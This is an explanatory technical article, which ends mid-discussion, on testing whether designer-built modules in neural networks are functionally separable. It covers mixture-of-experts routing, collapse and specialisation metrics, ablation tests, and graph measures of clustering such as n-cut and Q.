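# Testing whether the modules built into a neural network are functionally separable

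## What built-in modules are and what it means for them to be separable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. An input, coded as numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. These intermediate results, called activations, vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Training sets the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. An algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

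A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss is the sum, over all positions $t$ in a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token at that position: $-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. Each term is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and the feed-forward part then transforms the activation at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector that the next layer takes as its input.

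A built-in module is a part of a neural network that the designer marks off in advance, through the architecture or a training rule. In an ordinary network, nobody decides which weights will do which job. Marking off a module guarantees that the part exists, but only tests on the trained network can show whether it has a job of its own and whether an engineer can remove it, reuse it elsewhere, or change it without disrupting the rest.

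### Kinds of built-in module

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network in a transformer layer with many small ones, called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores process the token. The layer then adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its expert's score. Choosing which module handles which input is called routing. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a language model with 384 routed experts in each of its 40 layers. Six of them are active for any one token, alongside one shared expert that is always active. The purpose of this design is to let the model hold far more parameters than it computes with at each step, and no one assigns the experts to different subjects.

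Other designers do assign each module a function. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes networks assembled from named modules to answer questions about pictures. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", one module locates the red shapes, another locates the circles, a third shifts attention to the area above the circles, a fourth finds where that area overlaps the red shapes, and a fifth checks whether there is any overlap. The networks for "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?" use the same module to locate the dog.

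A designer can also reduce the number of connections between parts of a network. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) joined two small, densely connected networks through an adjustable fraction of the possible links. Each network receives an image of one handwritten digit. The correct answer is one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether the digits are both odd or both even, or one of each. Each network could therefore in principle identify its own digit and send the other network a single bit.

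Parameters can be reserved for one topic during training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method that lets chosen examples update only the weights in a chosen region. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, applied a variant to a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (parallel units of the attention part) and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units for Spanish. Within the layers, examples labelled as Spanish updated only those units, and setting them to zero after training was meant to remove the Spanish. Any Spanish stored in the remaining weights is leakage.

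Sometimes the modules are stored vectors instead of subnetworks. The Backpack, a design by Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, has 16 sense vectors for every word, and these stay the same in every context. For "science", one of them favours words like "fiction", another "replication", another "settled". A transformer computes only how much each sense vector counts at the moment, and the weighted sum

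$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j \sum_\ell \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

determines the prediction at position $i$, where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$ and $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ is its weight.

A codebook is a finite set of learned vectors called codes. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) replaced a layer's activation with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. They trained a small network on sequences of two-digit states, and one code activated on the 0 in state 40.

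Conditional memory is a table of learned vectors that the model looks up using the most recent tokens, so a familiar name always leads to the same entries. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a gate between 0 and 1 scales the retrieved vector before the network adds it in, and the gate moves towards zero when the entry does not fit the context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* combines 196 billion parameters of such tables with a mixture-of-experts model of 552 billion parameters.

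### Separate wiring and separate function

Structural modularity is the degree to which connections are dense within parts and sparse between them. One can compute it from the weights without running the network. Functional separability is the degree to which a part does a distinct job that one can remove, reuse or change without disturbing the others. Measuring it requires running the network, and usually damaging or altering it too. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) measures the two separately, with one index for how clustered the connections are and others for how distinctly two groups of neurons process inputs and produce outputs.

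Built-in modules and functional specialisation can each occur without the other. Béna and Goodman found that sparse wiring does not in general make the two halves of a network specialise. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites vision networks that learned faces and objects together and developed a separate subnetwork for each, although neither subnetwork was built in.

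In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) test for separability using double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience in which damaging one part impairs one function but spares a second, and damaging another part does the reverse. They trained recurrent networks (networks that process an input over several time steps) on 11 cognitive tasks. In one type of network, for two tasks with nothing in common, no grouping of neurons scored above 0.08 on their index of double dissociation. The score rose to 0.47 when they let a part be a set of directions running across many neurons. So when a built-in module fails a separability test, that is evidence against the boundary its designer chose, but the network may still have functions that are separable along other boundaries.

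### Four claims about a module

A network with two modules, A and B, might receive two numbers and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them. Given 3 and 4, it should output 7 or 12, depending on the signal. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) and *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) both use tasks of this kind. The designer hopes that A will add and B will multiply, and may claim up to four things about the resulting network.

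Specialisation means that different modules serve different subtasks. It fails completely in a collapse, where some modules go unused while others handle several subtasks. For example, module A might do both addition and multiplication while module B is unused.

Suppose module A adds and module B multiplies. Removal of A is clean if switching it off abolishes addition and leaves multiplication unchanged. Specialisation does not guarantee this. B may get its two numbers from A, which has learned to convert the raw input into a usable form, so switching A off disables both operations. B may also hold a second, weaker copy of addition, so the network can still add without A.

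Reuse means that the same module serves the same subtask wherever it occurs. Suppose the network now receives four numbers and outputs both $a+b$ and $c+d$. If it has a separate adder for each pair, removal works perfectly, because taking out either adder disables only its own sum. But the network isn't reusing an adder, and the disadvantage is that each one gets practice on only half of the sums. According to Csordás and colleagues, ordinary networks tend to end up like this. Conversely, a single module that does all the adding and multiplying may reuse its adder everywhere without being specialised at all.

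Local editing means changing what one module does without changing anything else. Csordás and colleagues argue that if two functions use disjoint weights, changing the weights of one does not affect the other, which would make local editing possible. But this assumes that the output of one module doesn't affect the other's task. Suppose module A adds and module B multiplies. A may also run during multiplication, with an output close to zero that the last layer adds in. Deleting A then does no harm to multiplication, because it only replaces a near-zero output with zero. Retraining A to subtract may do harm, because its new output may not be close to zero during multiplication. Deletion can also do more harm than editing. If B takes its numbers from a step in A before the addition, removing A breaks multiplication, but editing only the addition step does not affect B.

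Model editing means deliberately changing a trained network to alter one behaviour. For instance, Hewitt and colleagues changed the sense vectors of "MacBook" to tie the word to HP, and the model then continued a sentence about the MacBook by writing about HP. Judging such an edit requires checking three properties. Edit locality, or specificity, is the degree to which unrelated behaviour stays the same. For example, the model should still associate the iPhone with Apple. Edit generalisation means that the edit also takes effect when the edited statement is reworded. Edit propagation means that answers that follow logically from the edited statement change too, such as the city where the MacBook's maker has its headquarters.

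### Why training need not respect the design

The loss depends on the network's final output, and many internal arrangements give the same output. In the modular networks of Mittal and colleagues, the answer is a weighted sum of the modules' outputs, which for two modules is $\hat{y} = p_A y_A + p_B y_B$. Suppose the right answer is 7. Module A can output 7 with a weight of 1 while B has a weight of 0. Both can output 7 with a weight of one half each. Or A can output 10 and B can output 4, again with a weight of one half each, so that the weighted sum is right although neither module's output is. The loss is zero in all three cases, so it does not steer training toward the arrangement the designer intended.

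*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) states that the design guarantees that the modules can combine, but not that they specialise. Andreas and colleagues had expected specialisation to follow from training, writing in 2015 that it "arises naturally from the training objective". *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which it did not. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", one module should find all the dogs and a second should pick out the black ones. The network answered correctly, but the first module missed one of the dogs because it was doing both tasks at once.

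Some training objectives discourage a division of labour among modules. Mixture-of-experts training normally adds a load-balancing term to the loss, which penalises the model when a few experts take most of the tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that this term, when computed over only a few documents at a time, pushes the tokens of one document towards many different experts, although those tokens probably share a subject. This conflicts with their own method, which requires all tokens of a document to use a common pool of experts. They therefore compute the term over many, more varied documents at once, so that it spreads the load across documents and largely stops conflicting with that requirement. Training constraints such as the common pool, or the blocked updates of gradient routing, make separation more likely, but the finished network still needs to be tested.

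### Who needs the answer, and which tests give it

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe the aim of interpretability research as explaining a model's outputs, in terms people can understand, from its input and internal structure. Built-in modules seem to offer such an explanation because their parts are already labelled. If the labels are wrong, so is the explanation, and users cannot tell which module caused a mistake, as Subramanian and colleagues note. The stakes are higher when someone wants to remove knowledge, such as the knowledge Shilov and colleagues have in mind, which helps people make dangerous weapons. If some of it has leaked elsewhere in the model and remains after the removal, the model is less safe than its builders believe. Someone who corrects a single fact also needs to know which other facts will change as a result.

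The easiest evidence of specialisation to collect comes from recording which module is active on which inputs, or from training a small classifier to read a subtask's answer off a module's activations. Neither method shows that the network uses the activity or information it detects. Béna and Goodman, borrowing an example from the neuroscientists Ralph Adolphs and David Anderson, compare this to a speedometer, which tracks a car's speed but doesn't make the car move.

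Ablation means disabling part of a trained network, usually by setting its weights or its output to zero, and measuring how much performance drops. This gives direct causal evidence about whether a module can be removed cleanly. Disabling modules A and B in turn can also reveal a double dissociation, which would support specialisation as well. Disabling almost any large enough part of a network does some damage, so the result means little without a random-group control, in which randomly chosen parts of equal size are disabled. The keep-only test runs the network with one module, or one group of modules, and disables the rest. A module passes only if it can perform its subtask alone. Wang and colleagues report that groups of experts from standard mixture-of-experts models do badly on this test.

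Ablation can show that both sums in the four-number task need module A, but not whether they use the same weights inside it. To test for reuse, Csordás and colleagues therefore learn a weight mask for each occurrence of the subtask and compare the two masks. Each mask is an on-or-off choice for every frozen weight that isolates the weights sufficient for the subtask. Ablation also cannot replace a test of local editing, as the almost silent adder shows, so the tester has to make an edit and measure what else changes.

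All these tests require a list of subtasks. The list is obvious for a network that adds and multiplies, but nobody has one for ordinary text, so a module that looks unused or unspecialized may be doing a job the tester hasn't identified. Mittal and colleagues avoided this problem by training their networks on artificial data whose rules they had written.

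## Testing specialisation on data whose structure is known

A tester checks for specialisation by comparing how a network divides its work with how the task divides into subtasks. Ordinary text can be divided in several ways. A network trained on many languages could sensibly give each module one language, one language family or one subject, and a tester who looked only for languages would miss the other two. If the tester creates the data, there is one right division, and each example comes with a label for its subtask. The tester can also vary the number of subtasks and build a comparison network whose modules are matched to subtasks by hand.

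It makes sense to test a design on data with known structure before testing it on text. If its modules fail to separate subtasks that are labelled, unrelated and equally common, there is little reason to expect them to do better on text, where subtasks have none of these properties. Success on the simpler data does not show that the design will specialise on text.

### Building the data

Mittal and colleagues call each subtask a rule. In their simplest data, an example consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ for the rule. The correct answer is

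$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2,$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_c$ and $\beta_c$ depend on the rule. If rule 1 has coefficients 1 and 1, and rule 2 has 2 and −1, then the inputs 3 and 4 give 7 under rule 1 and 2 under rule 2.

To build such a data set, one chooses the number of rules, $R$, and draws a random pair of coefficients for each, which stays fixed across examples. For every example, one picks a rule with equal probability, draws the two numbers from a normal distribution and computes the answer, $y$. The network receives the numbers and the label and has to output $y$, or in an easier version only its sign. Mittal and colleagues repeated the procedure with five sets of coefficients for each setting, because one set might be unusually easy or hard.

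They created two more kinds of data for networks that process sequences. For recurrent networks, each rule is a different way of updating a running state from the latest input. For attention, each rule fixes which two other positions to look up, what to retrieve from them and how to combine it. In both, the rule can change at every position, so the network has to switch between modules several times within one sequence.

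### The networks to compare

Mittal and colleagues trained four types of network on these data. In the three modular ones, the output is a weighted sum in which module $m$ has a share $p_m$, and the shares add up to 1.

| Network | Output | What sets the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | $f(x, c)$ | Nothing: there is only one module |
| Modular | $\sum_m p_m f_m(x, c)$ | A confidence score that each module computes from the numbers and the label |
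| Modular, routed by label only | $\sum_m p_m f_m(x, c)$ | A separate small network that receives only the label |
| Oracle | $f_c(x, c)$ | The tester: module $c$ has the whole share under rule $c$ |

Comparing the modular network with the monolithic one shows whether dividing the network helps at all. The right module depends only on the label, so a modular network that also routes by the numbers is using irrelevant information. The network routed by label cannot do this, so its advantage over the ordinary modular network shows roughly how much routing by the numbers reduces performance. The estimate is rough because the two networks also compute their shares differently. Any remaining gap between label-only routing and the oracle comes from having to learn which module should handle which rule.

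With enough parameters, each network in the table can compute everything that the networks below it can, so the monolithic network could in principle reproduce the oracle's solution exactly. If the oracle still does better at equal size, training most likely failed to find a solution that the monolithic network could represent.

All four networks receive the label, so the oracle has no extra information. Studies on real data can easily omit this control. In *SpecDrop*, Wang and Lei (2026) trained a network with 20 parallel branches on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups. They fixed the routing in advance, giving each branch a larger share for one group. The network classified 79.2% of the photographs correctly, against 74.5% for an ordinary network that did not receive the group label. But the ordinary network reached 85.2% when Wang and Lei used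 the label to rule out its answers from other groups. The gain is therefore not evidence that routing makes better use of the label.

Mittal and colleagues calibrate their measurements of collapse and specialisation against a further baseline, random routing, which sets the shares without regard to the rule.

### Measuring collapse and specialisation

Suppose a network has three modules and has learned three equally common rules, with these shares:

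| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Rule 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Rule 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Modules 1 and 2 have mostly specialised in the first two rules, and they split the third between them. Module 3 is idle. Averaged over the rules, the modules' shares $p(m)$ are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas an even split would give each module $1/R$, or one third.

Mittal and colleagues measure collapse in two ways. Average collapse adds up how far the underused modules fall short of an even split, and scales the sum to lie between 0 and 1:

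$$C_A = \frac{R}{R-1}\sum_{m} \max\left(0, \frac{1}{R} - p(m)\right).$$

Only module 3 falls short, by one third, so $C_A = \frac{3}{2} \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.5$. Worst-case collapse depends only on the least used module:

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m).$$

Here worst-case collapse is $1 - 3 \times 0 = 1$, the maximum. Average collapse can be much lower. If one of 32 modules is idle and the rest share the work evenly, worst-case collapse is still 1, but average collapse is only about 0.03.

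Low collapse does not guarantee specialisation. If every module has a share of one third under every rule, both collapse scores are 0 even though no module has a rule of its own. *Independent Modular Networks* (2023) warns that several evenly used modules may all encode the same concept, and that the usual checks for collapse will not detect this. Mittal and colleagues therefore add three measures of specialisation, each 0 for a perfectly specialised network.

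The alignment score is the distance between the table of shares and the nearest table with exactly one 1 in every row and column and 0 everywhere else. Such a table pairs each rule with its own module. In the example, the nearest one pairs each rule with the module of the same number. The absolute differences add up to 0.2 in each of the first two rows and 2 in the third, or 2.4 in total. Dividing by 6, the most that two tables of this size can differ, gives 0.4. With 32 modules there are far too many pairings to try one by one, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one quickly.

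Inverse mutual information measures how little the rule tells an observer about which module is in use:

$$S_{IMI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r} p(m,r)\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}.$$

The sum is the mutual information between rule and module. It equals the uncertainty about the module when the rule is unknown, minus the average uncertainty that remains once the rule is known, with uncertainty measured by entropy, $-\sum p \log p$. In the example, modules 1 and 2 are equally likely overall, so the entropy is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. The entropy is 0.325 given rule 1 and given rule 2, and 0.693 given rule 3, which averages to 0.448. The mutual information is therefore $0.693 - 0.448 = 0.245$. Its maximum with three rules is $\log 3 \approx 1.099$, so the score is $1 - 0.245/1.099 \approx 0.78$. This is closer to random routing (1) than to the oracle (0), even though two of the three rules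 each go mostly to one module.

The adaptation score measures whether module use follows changes in how common the rules are. The tester draws many random mixtures of rules. For each, one sorts the rule frequencies $p$ and the resulting module shares $q$ by size, and adds up the differences:

$$S_A = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{mixtures}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{R} \left|p_{(k)} - q_{(k)}\right|.$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest rule frequency and $q_{(k)}$ the $k$-th largest module share. If the three rules in the example make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, the modules' shares become 0.62, 0.38 and 0, and the differences add up to 0.20. Equal shares for all modules would give 0.53. The example network gets a fairly good score on this mixture because the rule without a module of its own is rare. If the three rules were equally common, its score would be 0.67, so the average score over many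 mixtures is more informative than the score on any one.

### What Mittal and colleagues found

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks, using 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 rules and five network sizes. They trained each configuration from five random starting points and counted how often each type of network performed best on a task. The oracle was best 61.4% of the time, the modular network routed by label 20.5%, the monolithic network 10.8% and the ordinary modular network 7.3%.

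In a direct comparison, the ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one on 59.6% of tasks, often by a small margin. This share varied widely between settings. It was 89.6% with simple feed-forward modules that only had to predict the sign of $y$, but 13.6% with recurrent modules that had to predict its value. The study therefore does not support a general claim that dividing a network into modules improves it, but it gives stronger support to the claim that well-matched modules help when there are many rules. With only a few rules, the monolithic network often did as well or better.

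Collapse occurred whenever the network had to learn its own routing, and both collapse and specialisation got worse as the number of rules grew. Average collapse rose as well as worst-case collapse, which might rise simply because the least used of 32 modules is likely to be further below its fair share than the less used of two. Learned routing matched modules to rules better than random routing did, but much less well than the oracle. Routing by label alone reduced collapse and improved specialisation only marginally. Irrelevant information is therefore only part of the problem, because even a router that receives only the rule often fails to give each rule its own module.

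### Why modules collapse, and how to reduce it

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, explain how collapse can reinforce itself. A module that responds slightly more strongly at the start receives more training examples, which strengthen its response and bring it still more examples. Chance differences at the start can also produce specialists. In the mathematical model in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025), experts that happen to align with a task initially go on to learn it.

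Collapse was a familiar problem in learned routing before these studies. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, lists remedies such as load-balancing losses and rewards for using a variety of modules. Even use does not guarantee specialisation, however, so Rossigneux and Haroun added a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q).$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the set of module shares for input $i$, $\bar q$ is the average over a batch of $B$ inputs, and $H$ is entropy. Minimising the first term concentrates each input on one module, while the second term spreads the batch over all modules. In a test on 100 classes of photographs, with only the most strongly responding module run in each routed layer, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went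 to the same module about three times as often as they would by chance.

The loss contains no labels, so it can be used where the subtasks are unknown, but it does not specify which division to find. On the data of Mittal and colleagues, a network could minimise the loss by sending positive values of $x_1$ to one module and negative values to another. Both collapse and the match between modules and rules would then be zero. Only the ordinary task loss favours a more useful division. Running the method on rule-based data would show how often the task loss is enough to produce one.

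When task labels are available, the training loss can include them. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, generated sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Hindi is spoken widely in India" from templates and small tables of facts. Each combination of templates and table is one task. They proved that a one-layer mixture-of-experts transformer can give every task its own expert. In their experiments, a loss that encouraged routing by task matched experts to tasks much more clearly than standard losses did. These results suggest that, as in the study by Mittal and colleagues, ordinary training does not reliably find the specialised solution that the network can represent.

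### Limits of the test

Mittal and colleagues always used as many modules as rules, which their alignment score requires. A designer working with real data has no known number of rules to match. *How Many Experts Are Enough?* (2025) tested a method that adds experts early in training, using synthetic text generated from five underlying concepts. The resulting networks had an average of 12.4 experts over five runs, and their loss was lower than that of networks with a fixed number of experts. The text also had other structure, such as entities and their properties, so even on synthetic data the number of subtasks can depend on what the tester counts as a subtask.

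Mittal and colleagues used new examples at each training step, so their networks never ran short of data. This may understate the value of modules. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue from a simplified mathematical model that an ordinary network needs exponentially more examples as the number of input dimensions grows, while a modular network whose structure fits the task does not need more. If they are right, the advantage of modules should be largest when data are scarce, which Mittal and colleagues did not test.

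Mittal and colleagues also did not tune their training settings for each type of network. This may explain some of the collapse, since *Modular Deep Learning* lists training the router at a different speed from the modules as one remedy.

The oracle is a good upper reference point here because the rules' coefficients are drawn independently, so a module gains little from training on another module's rule. Real categories overlap, so perfectly separated routing may be a poor target on real data. When Wang and Lei sent each photograph only to the branch for its group, accuracy fell to 57.7%, below the 63.1% they got by giving all branches equal shares. Their successful version let every branch contribute to every photograph, with a share of about 11% for the assigned branch and 5% for each of the others.

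The most serious limitation is that all five scores are computed from the shares, which measure how much of a module's output the network uses, not what the module does. A module with a share of 0.1 can still dominate the answer if its output is large. Two modules with perfectly separate shares may have learned much the same computation. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) found that how heavily a large language model used a group of experts predicted neither how much the model depended on them nor how selective their effect was.

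Knowing the subtasks lets a tester measure function more directly. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) trained an ordinary network, without built-in modules, to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. The experimenters then silenced weights one at a time and recorded which of the five answers changed. Because $a(a+b)$ equals $a^2 + ab$, a tester can predict which computations it might share with the other tasks. In a network with built-in modules, the same procedure could show whether the weights that matter for a rule lie inside the module with the largest share.

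## Measuring how separate the connections are and what that predicts

Structural modularity is the easiest property of a modular network to measure, because it requires no labels, list of subtasks or input data. Neuroscientists often infer from high structural modularity that the modules do different jobs, and *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) notes that high modularity in neural systems often goes along with specialised subnetworks. Artificial networks allow a direct test of this inference, because an experimenter can set the number of connections between two modules and then measure what each module does.

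### Turning a network into a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, and each edge can have a strength. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treat each neuron as a node and each weight between two neurons as an edge. The strength of the edge is the absolute value of the weight, so weights of −4 and 4 give equally strong edges.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed into neurons 3 and 4 with these weights:

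| | To neuron 3 | To neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|
| From neuron 1 | 4 | −1 |
| From neuron 2 | 1 | −4 |

The designer put neurons 1 and 3 in module A and neurons 2 and 4 in module B. A neuron's degree is the total strength of its edges, which is 5 for all four neurons. A module's volume is the sum of its neurons' degrees, which is 10 for both modules. Two edges connect the modules, and their combined strength is 2.

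The normalised cut, or n-cut, adds up the share of each group's volume that crosses its boundary:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups and $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges between group $X_i$ and all other neurons. In the example, the n-cut is $2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4$. Dividing by $k$ gives 0.2, so on average a fifth of a module's connection strength leads out of it. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate.

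The Q score compares the connections within groups with what one would expect by chance:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{ij}\left[A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right]\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

$A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_i$ is the degree of neuron $i$, and $m$ is the total strength of all edges. The factor $\delta(c_i, c_j)$ is 1 if the two neurons are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The subtracted term is the expected strength between the two neurons if the edges were random but every neuron kept its degree. In the example, 8 of the total strength of 10 lies within modules, a share of 0.8. The expected share is 0.5, so $Q = 0.3$.

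When the groups have equal volumes, the two scores contain the same information, since $Q = 1 - 1/k - \text{n-cut}/k$. Q therefore cannot exceed $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two groups and about 0.92 for twelve, so a Q of 0.45 is close to the maximum for two modules but only about half the maximum for twelve.

### Finding groups and comparing them with shuffled networks

In an ordinary network, nobody has marked off any groups, so one has to search for a good division. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which starts from the matrix

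$$L_{\text{norm}} = D^{-1}(D - A),$$

where $D$ has the neurons' degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per neuron, that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues assign similar numbers to strongly connected neurons. In the four-neuron example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same number for every neuron. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector is (1, −1, 1, −1), which puts neurons 1 and 3 on one side and neurons 2 and 4 on the other.

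To find $k$ groups, the algorithm takes the $k$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. It uses each neuron's entries in these eigenvectors as coordinates, then runs k-means to group neurons whose coordinates are close together. Filan and colleagues usually look for 12 groups. Another method is to search for the division with the highest Q. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, calls this one of the most sensitive ways to detect groups. A simple version starts with every neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger raises Q the most.

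Such a search will find some division in any network. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, some groups will have strong internal connections by luck. Filan and colleagues therefore randomly shuffle the weights within each layer, cluster the shuffled network from scratch and compute its n-cut. They do this 50 times. Shuffling keeps the same weights in each layer, so any difference in n-cut comes from how training arranged them. A network with a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions is more clustered than expected by chance, with a $p$-value below 0.02.

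Comparing networks with their shuffled copies can reverse a conclusion. In one experiment, Filan and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded small eigenvalues, to make the network easier to divide. It lowered the average n-cut of ten small networks from 10.02 to 8.93, but their shuffled copies averaged 8.14. The term had made the weights more uneven, and their arrangement was less clustered than a typical random one. The term worked better in networks that were then pruned, meaning that training gradually removed their smallest weights. Their average n-cut was 5.51, against 6.31 for their shuffled copies, and seven of the ten had a lower n-cut than every shuffled copy. These pruned networks were 89.6% accurate on a digit-recognition task, compared with 93.4% for pruned networks trained without the term.

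Pruning alone can be similarly misleading. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research, describes networks trained on random images with random labels, which they could not learn. Pruning made these networks more clustered, but no more clustered than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

Training on real images does produce some structure. Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and then pruned 90% of the weights. When they searched for ten groups, all ten trained networks were more clustered than all 320 of their shuffles. But the effect was small. The average n-cut was 7.14, against 7.40 for the shuffles, which means that about 71% of an average group's connection strength still led out of the group, compared with 74% in the shuffles. Six large networks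 trained to classify photographs into 1,000 classes were also reliably more clustered than their shuffles. Medium-sized networks trained on smaller photographs usually were not, unless training included both pruning and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

Filan and colleagues also tested whether a task with separate parts leads to more separate connections. They placed two images side by side and trained networks to output the last digit of the sum of their class numbers, so that each half needed its own processing. In a control task, both images had the same class, and the network had to name it. Compared with the control networks, networks trained on sums had n-cuts that were further below those of their shuffled versions, but no lower in absolute terms.

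### Scoring the designer's modules

For a network with built-in modules, one should score both the designer's partition and the best one that a search finds with the same number of groups. In the four-neuron example, these are the same. If the designer had instead put neurons 1 and 4 in one module and neurons 2 and 3 in the other, the designer's partition would have a Q of −0.3 and an n-cut of 1.6, but the search would still find a partition with a Q of 0.3. The connections would still be clearly divided, but along a different boundary from the designer's.

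The score for the partition found by search and the score for the designer's partition need different baselines. The search has to be rerun on each shuffled network because it can exploit chance arrangements of weights, while the designer's partition should stay fixed because it did not come from a search. If the architecture rules out most connections between modules, shuffling weights into the forbidden positions would make almost any such network look well separated by comparison, simply because the designer left out those connections. Shuffling weights only among the permitted connections tests whether training has separated the modules further. Filan and colleagues report that in pruned networks, both the pattern of remaining connections and the arrangement of weights on them contributed to clustering.

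A designer can also encourage modules without removing any connections. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. Before training, they multiplied every weight between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and every weight between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. This made fully connected networks more clustered after training, without reducing accuracy. A milder version increased clustering much less in convolutional networks, which process images with small filters. Filan and colleagues scored the groups that their search found. They would also have to score the groups defined by the tags to show whether training had kept the original boundaries.

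### Weaknesses of the scores

If all neurons are in one group, Q is always 0, however they are connected. If every neuron is its own group, no edge lies within a group, so Q is always negative (−0.25 in the example). Searching for the highest Q is therefore a poor way to recognise a network that has no divisions or one whose neurons are all separate. This matters when testing built-in modules because the tester needs to be able to conclude that two modules are really one.

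Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023), in *Neural Sculpting*, ran into both problems when grouping a layer's neurons by the later neurons they connect to, and added a separability test for these cases. Suppose there are 20 later neurons, and one neuron connects to 10 of them and another to 8. By chance, the two would share $10 \times 8 / 20 = 4$ connections on average. If they share fewer, the test treats them as separable.

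The n-cut has the opposite bias, since a single group has a perfect n-cut of 0. It is only useful for comparing partitions with the same number of groups, and the choice of that number can change the result. Filan and colleagues got similar results with 4, 7, 10 and 12 groups, but with 2 groups none of their networks was significantly more clustered than its shuffled versions. Their positive results are therefore little evidence about designs with two modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) instead infers the number of groups from the largest gap between eigenvalues. A network that handles four inputs separately, for example, should have four eigenvalues near 0 and the rest near 1.

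Very small groups can also distort the n-cut. Filan and colleagues found that some of their networks had an n-cut near zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, so they discarded these networks and trained new ones. Papers that report an n-cut should therefore also report the group sizes.

Another problem is that different weights can compute the same function. Many networks use neurons that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias (a constant added to its input) by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10, doesn't change the network's output. But it does change the edge strengths, and usually both scores.

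One can avoid this problem by building the graph from what neurons do instead of from their weights. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* computes Q twice, once from the weights and once from the correlations between neurons' activity. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares eight measures of similarity between neurons in 249 small networks trained to recognise digits. Four are upstream measures, which depend on how inputs affect neurons, such as whether two neurons tend to be active on the same images. The other four are downstream measures, which depend on how neurons affect the output, such as whether changing either of two neurons shifts the same answers.

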